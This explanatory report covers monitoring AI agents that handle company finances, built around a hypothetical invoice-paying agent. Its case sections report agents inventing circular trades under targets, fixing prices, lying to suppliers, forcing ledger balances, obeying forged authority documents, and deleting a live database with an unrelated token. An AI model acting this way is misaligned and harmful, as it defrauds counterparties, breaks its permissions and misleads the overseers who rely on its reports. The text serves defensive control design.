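# Monitoring deployed AI agents to catch financial mismanagement and other unexpected actions

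## What an AI agent in operations does, and where it can be checked

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces text in reply. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. When a supplier asks for payment, a chatbot can draft a reply, but an agent can also look up the order, enter the invoice in the books and send the money. Companies now use agents in accounts, purchasing, customer service and IT operations, where mistakes take effect at once because the agent acts on the real bank account or the live database. Monitoring a deployed agent, in the broad sense, covers limiting what it can reach, checking its actions, finding errors the checks missed, stopping the agent and repairing the damage.

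Large companies have been the fastest to scale up their use of AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on the consultancy McKinsey's latest survey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June. Forty percent of respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, so ordinary chatbots should not inflate the count. However, the figures rely on employees' reports about their employers, and respondents may differ on whether a large pilot counts as scaling.

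Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that the share of "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026. The figure comes from Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something.

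The 65 percent is a share of downloads, not of actions. Stein found download counts for 3,854 of the 19,388 packages in the study, and treated one installation of a package as one use of every tool inside it. Nobody observed whether an agent then called the tool. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Action tools make up 36 percent of tools published. So the direction of the trend is credible, but the 65 percent is weak evidence of what agents inside companies mostly do. The number of packages that can make payments may be more informative. It rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

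### One invoice, from email to payment

A hypothetical wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its supplier invoices. The invoice agent handles 200 invoices per working day, averaging €1,500 each, so it pays out about €300,000 a day. Each invoice takes about 25 tool calls, which are requests to other software such as "pay this invoice" or "delete this file", so the agent makes about 5,000 calls a day. It has access to the company's email, purchase orders and ledger, and to a bank account holding €2 million, enough for a little under seven days of normal payments.

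Real designs come close to this. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists enterprise agents, with separate ones for capturing invoices, matching them to order lines, handling exceptions and settling disputes with suppliers. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) describes a more cautious blueprint for smaller companies. Its agent compares the invoice with the order and the goods receipt, then proposes a booking. The agent cannot release a payment above a threshold on its own, and finance staff stay accountable for posting and payment. The invented agent has more freedom than this one, so it is more useful for thinking about controls.

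All such agents run on the same cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, sometimes called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the operator's instructions, a list of the available tools, and the task. The model returns either a finished message or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request.

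Suppose a packaging supplier emails an invoice for €1,500. The model requests the email and the harness fetches it. The email mentions an attached PDF, so the model requests that next and extracts the supplier's name, the order number, the amount and the bank details. It then requests the supplier's record to compare the bank details with those on file, the purchase order to check what the company ordered and at what price, and the goods receipt to check what arrived. It also searches the ledger to check whether the company has already paid the invoice. So far, every call has only read data. The model then requests a ledger entry and a bank transfer, reads the bank's confirmation, marks the invoice as paid and writes to the supplier. With a few repeated searches and a badly scanned page, the total reaches 25 calls.

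The model never contacts the bank directly. It writes a request that ordinary software carries out, and the company can inspect the request and refuse it before that happens. How well this works depends on where the limits are enforced. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools from elsewhere run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. The invoice agent's connection to the bank would therefore need its own limits, whatever the harness does.

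A trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and results in one piece of work. The loop also produces most of this record, because the model needs the earlier steps to choose the next one. But when a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. A company that wants to check months later what its agent read therefore has to store the trace somewhere else.

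### Where the company can step in

A company can act before the agent runs, before a particular action takes effect, or afterwards.

Permissions set before the run determine which tools the agent has, which accounts it can reach and how much it can spend. If the invoice agent has no tool or login that can change a supplier's bank details, it can't change them, even if it receives an email with instructions to do so. During the run, a pre-action check, which is a rule, program or model, can refuse a tool call before the harness carries it out, for example because the amount on the transfer differs from the amount on the order. After the run, review and repair consist of finding the wrong payment, asking for the money back and correcting the books.

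Accountants call these measures preventive and detective controls. A preventive control, such as a permission or a pre-action check, makes a wrong action impossible or blocks it before it takes effect. A detective control finds a wrong action after it has taken effect. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies design both for each significant risk, along with corrective controls, which put things right. (COSO is a committee of five American accounting and auditing associations, and its general framework for internal control dates from 2013.) One of the paper's examples combines preventive and detective controls. An agent that matches entries in the books posts a match by itself only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no company policy; the rest go to a person. Several people must approve any change to the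 threshold, and staff then sample the postings to check whether they are still accurate.

A detective control is often a monitor, which is a program, model or person that reviews an agent's actions and raises alerts. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Even a 1% rate on 5,000 harmless calls a day produces 50 false alerts for someone to review.

The value of a detective control depends on how fast it works. Exposure is the largest loss an agent can cause before someone notices and stops it. Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent pay every invoice twice, so that €600,000 leaves the account each day instead of €300,000. A comparison with the bank statement every evening would find the fault after €300,000 of excess payments. A weekly comparison would come too late if no money came in, because the account would be empty during the fourth day. If nothing limits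 the size of a transfer, the exposure is the full €2 million however often anyone checks, because a single call could move it all.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that constraining agents is not enough, because constraints assume that a company can predict the failures, and monitoring is needed for the ones it cannot predict. That seems right, but monitoring cannot replace constraints. A company can reverse a mistaken ledger entry the next morning, but it may never recover the money from a mistaken transfer. The harder an action is to undo, the more the company has to rely on permissions and pre-action checks, even though these only cover failures that someone thought of.

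Agents put particular strain on an older control called segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or program may both start and approve a transaction, or both make it and record it. In a wholesaler without agents, a buyer places the order, the warehouse confirms the delivery, a bookkeeper enters the invoice and a manager releases the money, so a false payment gets through only if a colleague colludes or is careless. The invoice agent both makes the payment and records it. COSO applies the rule to AI by separating the people who can configure a system from those who approve or review its output. A company could also split the work between two agents, but they would be less independent than they seem. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying models and that a fault in a model affects every agent built on it, so the second agent may well repeat the first one's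 mistake.

Reconciliation means comparing the company's own books with an independent record, such as a bank statement. It is a strong check because the invoice agent can write anything in the ledger but cannot edit the bank's record of what left the account.

### Why existing controls fit imperfectly

The controls most companies already have for staff and software don't fit AI agents very well. Controls for staff assume a person with a job description, who works at human speed and can be asked what they were thinking. Controls for software assume that a program that passed its tests will keep doing the same thing until someone changes it. COSO contrasts the rule-based bots in its earlier guidance, which follow fixed logic, with generative AI, whose output is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong. It recommends treating that output as a claim that needs validation. Regulators have been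 slower to adapt. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that the model risk guidance American bank supervisors revised in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

The most obvious difference between the invoice agent and a human clerk is speed. Over an eight-hour day, the agent makes a tool call about every six seconds and finishes 25 invoices an hour. If it misread the discount terms, it could repeat the mistake on a whole morning's invoices, whereas a new clerk might ask a colleague by the third one.

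An agent can also handle the same invoice differently from one run to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 on one set of general assistance tasks and one set of airline customer service tasks. They ran each task five times and turned off randomness where a model had a setting for it. They measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are predictable. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. Averaged over the tasks, consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably do better. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order, which makes it harder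 to define a normal trace.

The evidence is narrow because the team tested only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each. But *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse: an agent that has completed a task once may fail when it tries again. For the wholesaler, a successful trial run is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. Small error rates also add up. If each tool call were correct 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 25 calls for an invoice would be correct 97.5 percent of the time, and about five invoices a day would contain an error. This is one reason to follow COSO's advice and ask first whether a task needs generative AI. A fixed program can compare an invoice total with an order total by subtraction, and it will do so the same way every time.

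An agent can also be misled by the text it reads. An accounts program treats an invoice as data, but a language model receives it in the same prompt as its instructions. The harness can label some parts of the prompt as more authoritative than others, but these labels only guide the model. Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or document that an agent wrongly treats as instructions, such as a line in small print asking it to send payment to a new account. Guda and colleagues, who built an agent system that checks the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product, kept raw documents away from the model and passed on only the fields it needed. In their view, this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because an attacker can still put a crafted value in one of those fields.

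The same deployment also had a problem with access rights, though no attacker was involved. The institution assigned rights by job role and had no procedure for an agent with one bounded task. It therefore gave the agents general service accounts, which are logins for software, with permissions far broader than any single task required. Reviewers of access rights later found grants that matched no role. This is a single case described by the people who built the system, but any company that assigns access by job title could have the same problem.

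Narrower credentials would help, but an agent can still do the wrong thing with only the rights it needs. The invoice agent must be able to pay suppliers. When it pays a forged invoice, the login is genuine, the account holds enough money, and the transfer is of a kind the agent makes 200 times a day. A control that checks only whether the agent may make payments will let this one through. Catching it requires checking the payment's recipient, its amount, and the order it is for.

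## Learn the ways agents mismanage money

A forged invoice is only one way an agent with valid access can lose money. Agents have also bargained badly, let small bookkeeping errors pile up, inflated their results to meet a target, fixed prices with competitors, and wasted computing their owners pay for. Most of the public evidence comes from experiments and simulations, where researchers can read every message and ledger entry. These tests are good at showing how a failure unfolds and where it first becomes visible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens in an ordinary company.

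### Poor commercial judgement

In spring 2025 Anthropic let an agent based on its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, ordered goods by email and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent. *Project Vend*, by the software developer Willison, quotes the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

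The shop lost money. Customers started asking for tungsten cubes, a novelty item, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It then bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

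Anthropic's staff soon talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, then into lowering prices it had already quoted, and sometimes into giving goods away. One employee asked why the shop had a 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anyone who read only the agent's messages would have thought the problem solved, while the sales records would have shown that the discounts had resumed.

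Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to newer models and better tools. The stock system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and the agent could collect a customer's money before ordering. The agent still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to make each purchase. Weeks with a negative margin became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

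Anthropic also had a second agent, Seymour Cash, supervise Claudius as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash.

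Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, including an eagerness to please that probably came from their training as helpful assistants. When an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of a large amount of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract.

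A reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots can let through many more wrong payments than one that doesn't. Suppose four of the invoice agent's 200 daily payments are wrong, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of wrong payments, whatever their cause. Then an average of 0.4 wrong payments a day get through, or about one every two or three days. Now suppose the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, and two of the four errors are of a kind that the model doesn't recognise. The reviewer misses both of those and 10 percent of the other two, so an average of 2.2 wrong payments a day get through. Its log would still contain plenty of refusals, as Cash's did.

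Anthropic credits more of the improvement to procedure. It instructed Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either. The quoted prices rose and the delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. A third agent that handled only custom merchandise also did well, perhaps because its role was clearly separate. It's hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals.

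New customers put much more pressure on the agent. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal installed the shop in its newsroom, and Joanna Stern described the result in an article that To Vima republished. After nearly 70 journalists had joined the chat, one of them used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then declared a day of free goods. Another journalist cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut all prices to zero. Around the same time it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

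The second version, with a newer model and Seymour Cash in charge, held out for a while. Then a reporter uploaded forged incorporation papers and board minutes that suspended Cash's authority to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that long conversations had filled the model's working memory and made it lose track of its instructions. The journalists were trying to break the system, and Anthropic told them that the model had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use. But people also try to deceive companies that pay suppliers. The closest equivalent for the invoice agent would be a convincing fake letter from a supplier announcing a new bank account.

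In both trials the concessions grew before the losses became large, so a company can monitor how much its agent gives away. It should count every kind of concession, because someone who counted only discounts in the second phase of Project Vend would have seen an 80 percent improvement. For the invoice agent, the concessions to count are payments above the order price, deductions it fails to claim for missing goods, and early payments that earn no discount.

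Agents can also lose money slowly by working for bad clients. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated startup for a year, starting with $200,000. About a third of the clients were traps. Once an agent accepted a job from one, the simulation added work until the deadline was nearly impossible to meet. These clients paid well, and agents could recognise them only by noticing that their jobs kept failing. Three models finished with more than $1 million on average, but seven finished with less than they started with. Failure to spot the bad clients accounted for 47 percent of bankruptcies.

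The agents could see only their 20 most recent turns, so they had to write down anything they would need later. In two thirds of the runs, they didn't record any clients to avoid. The evidence is limited to three runs per model, and newer models have since come out. Still, a wholesaler can count disputes and shortages per supplier instead of relying on its agent's memory. If one supplier delivers short on every order and the agent pays each invoice in full, the count will show this within a few weeks.

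### Errors that build up in the books

A bad price usually costs money on one sale, but a bookkeeping error carries over into later months. If January's closing balance is wrong, February starts from the wrong figure, and whoever closes February's books has to find an error made a month earlier.

An early test of this was AccountingBench, which the New York research team Penrose published in 2025. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* explains that the test measured how well popular models could close the books of a real business over one year. Penrose reported that accuracy started above 95 percent and fell as the months passed. Some models also used unrelated transactions to force balances to agree. Those models are now old, but this failure matters because it defeats the check meant to catch it.

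Suppose the invoice agent pays a €1,500 packaging invoice twice but records it once. At the end of the month, its ledger shows €411,500 in the bank, while the bank statement shows €410,000. The agent has instructions to make the two agree, so it records an unpaid €1,500 invoice from a cleaning company as paid. Both figures are now €410,000 and the reconciliation passes, but the packaging supplier still has €1,500 too much, and the ledger now also hides the fact that the cleaning company hasn't been paid. The first sign of a problem may be a payment reminder from the cleaning company.

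More recent tests separate the skills involved. The simplest result is DualEntry's score across many kinds of accounting task. DualEntry sells accounting software and has an interest in showing that general-purpose models need its product. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that DualEntry tested 19 models on 101 tasks, from classifying transactions to closing the month, and that the best model was 77.3 percent accurate. In DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 79.2 percent, a difference of two tasks out of about a hundred. Neither figure shows whether the errors were easy to notice.

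*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at where the errors arise. It tested six models on invoices, contracts, bank statements and other documents generated for imaginary businesses. The models had to turn each set of documents into ledger entries, cite the documents behind every entry, and produce a balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes. The best model got 46 percent of the balance sheets exactly right.

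The researchers also used an ordinary program to add up the models' entries. For DeepSeek Chat, the program reached the correct balance sheet in 47.3 percent of cases, while the model's own balance sheet was correct in only 6.7 percent. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. These models often wrote the right entries but then reported totals that did not match them. A company can easily avoid this failure by always using an ordinary program to total the agent's entries.

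Wrong citations are harder to fix. In a smaller set of 143 bundles, 52 percent of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, and firmer instructions about citing barely changed this. Such an entry looks correct in the ledger, and people can only spot the error by opening the cited document. For example, the invoice agent could book €1,500 for packaging against a delivery note for a different order, making it appear that an order has arrived when it has not.

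Tumpati and colleagues also tried giving the models feedback. A program compared each model's reported balance sheet with the one its entries implied, gave the model the difference, and allowed one correction. The share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families, but the smaller models became worse at spotting bundles whose documents contradicted one another, where the right answer is to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. Their detection rate fell by 13 to 52 points. It seems that a model told that its totals disagree may concentrate on making them agree. The documents were artificial and the six models were not the strongest of 2026, so the exact rates will not transfer to a real accounts department, but the conflict between correcting totals and reporting contradictions may well occur there too.

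Models also make more mistakes as tasks get longer. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) begins with the example of an agent that has to compare a 20,000-line list of invoices with purchase orders. Its tests were simpler: models worked through long lists record by record, doing sums, sorting codes, looking up values or rearranging tables. As the combined input and output grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), average accuracy across seven models fell by 62.8 percent in relative terms. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 90.9 to 55.4 percent of records correct, and it completed only 41 of the 240 longest documents without error.

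The models mostly understood what to do but lost their place. For instance, they would correctly sort a list of codes that was not the one in the input. The accounting equivalent is a correct calculation on the wrong invoice. When records had no numbers, one omission could shift every record after it. Willette and colleagues therefore recommend numbering each record, saving results in batches and splitting long jobs into small ones. These results are probably pessimistic, because the team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever it could. It also tested only models whose weights are public, because others often refused the task or stopped early. But the wholesaler has about 4,200 invoices a month, and it takes almost no effort to check that the invoice numbers in the output match those in the input.

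Newer models still make mistakes in month-end work. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes tests built from tasks that more than 40 accounting professionals wrote about fictional companies. (Mercor sells expert-made data and tests to AI developers, and Ramp sells finance software.) A model might notice a discrepancy early on, then leave it out of its final ledger entry or contradict it. Mercor attributes 79 percent of the failures of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, and 75 percent of those of GPT-5.6 Sol to faulty reasoning. These percentages don't show how often the models failed. The trace may contain a warning that never reaches the ledger, so someone who reviews only the final entries will miss it.

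### Misconduct under targets

A sales manager who is about to miss a target can ask a friendly competitor to buy something at an absurd price and promise to buy something equally overpriced in return. Both companies record a sale, and neither is better off. Auditors call this a circular trade.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would do the same. The team, from the Japanese AI company Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA, simulated a coffee market with two farms, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an AI agent that could message and trade with any of the others. Eight models first took turns running one roaster for 90 simulated days, instructed only to maximise net income. The researchers saw no misconduct, and none of these agents messaged the rival roaster.

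They then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. They threatened to replace any agent that missed it, and told each agent that only revenue counted and that it could choose its own method. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, managed Roaster A in every run, and four models took turns managing Roaster B.

In one run with Astra on both sides, Roaster B proposed on the first day that the two firms sell each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $800 a kilogram. Roaster A agreed and raised the price to $1,000, about 60 times the market price, with 90 days to pay. For the coffee it delivered, each firm recorded $30,000 of revenue and $30,000 owed to it by the other. For the coffee it received, each recorded $30,000 of new stock and $30,000 that it owed. No cash moved within the 30 days and each firm held as much coffee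 as before, but each exceeded its revenue target by $10,000.

The next experiment replaced the revenue target with a net income target of $8,000 in 30 days. Two copies of Astra each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000. Each kilogram had cost about $7, so each firm booked a profit of about $11,993. Each firm recorded the kilogram it bought as stock worth $12,000, which would become an expense only when the firm used or sold it. Roaster B then turned away real orders from both retailers, because filling them would have used up the $12,000 kilogram first.

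This second scheme depends on nobody asking what the stock is worth. In some runs, the researchers revalued all stock at the end of the period at recent market prices, and ignored any sale between two firms that had also traded in the opposite direction. The $12,000 kilogram would then lose almost all its value, and with it the profit. The number of runs, out of three, with an inflated circular trade was as follows:

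| Model running Roaster B | Revenue target | Net income target, stock not revalued | Net income target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revaluation made the inflated trades rare, but the two Astra agents looked for a way around it. Shortly before the end, they stopped selling their better coffee to retailers, then sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

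Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected every proposal, saying the sales would have no economic substance. Three runs are too few to rely on this result, since an agent that accepted 63 percent of such offers would still refuse three in a row about one time in twenty. The difference between three runs and two is even weaker evidence. The other models could also only respond to Astra, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have proposed themselves. A threat of replacement combined with complete freedom of method is an unusually strong invitation to cheat, although a bonus scheme for human managers can come close.

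Sugiura and colleagues stopped the inflated trades by adding one sentence to the instructions. They tested two versions with Astra running both roasters. One warned that an external auditor would review every transaction and report any that was not at a market price. The other prohibited sales without economic substance as fraud. Neither version produced an inflated circular trade in three runs. Roaster A's average revenue fell from $34,514 to a little over $17,000, below the target. The agents instead tried to reach the target by selling real coffee below cost, and Roaster A went from a net income of $187 to a loss of $2,065 with the audit warning and $3,896 with the prohibition.

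A company should include a sentence like this, since it takes no effort. But it should also review the target, because the honest attempts to meet it lost more money than the fraud did. The same could happen in accounts. If the wholesaler told its invoice agent to have no overdue invoices at month's end, the agent could pay disputed invoices or change their due dates. Circular trades tend to show up as revenue that brings in no cash, from a customer that is also a supplier. Comparing the books with outside records can expose them more systematically.

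### Price collusion and misled suppliers

Some misconduct makes the accounts look better. An agent that fixes prices with a competitor brings in more cash, and every entry in the ledger can be accurate. The company loses money later, if at all, through a fine or a lawsuit.

Andon Labs has reported such behaviour from several Claude models in Vending-Bench, its simulated version of the shop. In the current version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, some suppliers try to cheat it, and its score is averaged over five runs. In a related version called the Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email one another. The instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, an instruction no sensible company would give.

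The agents also misled suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 lied to them about exclusivity and to customers about refunds, according to Andon Labs findings quoted by Inc. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later Fable 5 told a supplier it had a lower quote from a competing distributor when it had none. Claude Opus 5 then achieved a record average balance of $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* lists invented supplier bids and ignored refund complaints among its methods. An invented quote might save a purchasing department a few hundred euros on an order, but it could cost far more if the supplier finds out.

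Agents often made price agreements too. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and steered competitors towards expensive suppliers. In a later contest, the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with rival agents.

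This behavior has not steadily improved or worsened in newer models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and had dropped their other deceptive practices. Some of those practices then returned in Fable 5. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but Andon Labs found that a larger share of its emails concerned coordination too.

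A company that switches to a new version of a model therefore cannot assume that it will behave like the old one. The company also needs to read the model's emails and the text it produces while working, because financial records alone can miss misconduct. In its working text from one run, Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal", then later considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization". Its emails contained the price-fixing offers, but the bank statement would have shown only higher income. Andon Labs also tried to get Fable 5 to commit insurance fraud, and it refused. Andon Labs speculates that the model may decide what to refuse based on how easy an act is to detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

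All of this happened in simulations, and Fable 5 often wrote that its customers were not real. That may have made it more likely to cheat than it would be in a live business. A wholesaler can still run the check with little effort, because a purchasing agent has little reason to write to competitors.

### Runaway usage bills

An agent can waste money without touching the company's bank account, because the company pays a provider for the text the model reads and writes. In a mild case from Project Vend, Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents Claudius and Seymour Cash had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash said the session had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with firmer instructions, but its account does not include their cost. Agents that run a business alone can get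 stuck too. He et al. recall that all the models in the original Vending-Bench fell into loops from which they rarely recovered.

Loops are expensive because the harness resends the whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds k tokens, step n sends about n × k tokens, and the total over n steps is k × n(n + 1)/2. Suppose each of the invoice agent's tool calls adds 2,000 tokens and the provider charges €2 per million tokens. An invoice with 25 calls then uses 650,000 tokens and costs €1.30, or €260 a day for 200 invoices. If the agent gets stuck on one invoice and makes 250 calls, ten times as many, it uses almost 63 million tokens and costs about €125, nearly a hundred times as much.

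The growth stops when the history reaches the model's limit and the harness shortens it, but by then every call is expensive. Suppose an agent loops from six in the evening until eight in the morning, making a call every six seconds and sending 200,000 tokens each time. It makes 8,400 calls and spends €3,360, about thirteen times the normal daily cost. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which would reduce the bill, but several agents looping at once would multiply it. One such night costs little compared with the €2 million in the wholesaler's account, but thirty would cost about €100,000, which could happen if nobody checks the spending until the provider's monthly invoice arrives.

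The cost of normal usage also varies more than list prices might suggest. In CoffeeBench, running one roaster for 90 simulated days cost an average of $2.10 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $155.90 with Claude Opus 5.5. The standard deviation for Opus was $64.40, so the same task with the same model could easily cost half as much again. Setting a model to reason less did not always save money. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra stopped writing scripts that bundled many commands, made almost twice as many model calls, and cost more overall. The company should therefore measure what a typical invoice costs to process before setting a spending cap, and monitor the number of calls per invoice. If an agent that normally needs 25 calls has made 100, it probably needs attention, and the company can see this from the call count within minutes.

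### Where each failure shows first

For a company that pays suppliers and sells goods, these are the places to look:

| Failure | First sign | Record in which it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Selling too cheaply | Prices below purchase cost | Sales records compared with stock costs |
| Giving in to customers or suppliers | A rising total of discounts, refunds, credits and overpayments | Credit notes; payments compared with orders |
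| Accepting forged authority | A sudden change of rules, prices or bank details after a message or document arrives | Trace and change history |
| Staying with a bad partner | Repeated shortages, disputes or losses with the same company | Supplier or customer history |
| Losing track in a long job | Missing or duplicated invoice numbers | Input list compared with ledger entries |
| Forcing balances to agree | A reminder for an invoice that the ledger shows as paid | Supplier statements and correspondence |
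| Dropping a known discrepancy | A problem noted during the work but absent from the final entry | Trace compared with ledger |
| Circular trading | Revenue without cash from a customer that is also a supplier | Sales and purchase ledgers, bank statement |
| Price fixing or lying to suppliers | Messages to competitors, or quotes that nobody can produce | Outgoing email and trace |
| Runaway usage | Far more tool calls than usual for one task | Provider's usage log and trace |

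## Learn the other unexpected actions agents take

Agents can do serious damage without making a wrong payment. They have deleted live data, agreed to deals their owners could not afford, moved money without being asked, and given false reports about their own work. Most known cases come from real use rather than simulations, but often the only detailed account comes from one of the parties involved.

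### Deleted data

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database with a single request to Railway, which hosted it. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the company's founder, Crane, wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether Railway could recover the data.

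By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when some login details did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. This required an API token, a long password that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete live data.

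Railway's version agrees on the central steps. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent found a long-lived token on the user's computer, the token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for any other program with a valid token. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. If a person had deleted the same volume from Railway's web dashboard, Railway would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours, and anyone with access could have cancelled it. Railway had not built this delay into the route that programs use.

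The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so they disappeared too, and that the latest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says the request made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery.

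Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some new customers were still paying for PocketOS through Stripe, a payment service, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

Railway now also delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, and it delays the deletion of backups. This would have made the PocketOS incident much less serious, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. The delay helps less when nobody notices a deletion for a week.

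Crane also complained that Railway gave every token full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating one didn't make the choice clear. Both may be partly right, because apart from a separate system for outside apps, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which workspace, project or environment a program can reach, but don't seem to limit what it can do there. A token for changing a live system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's data.

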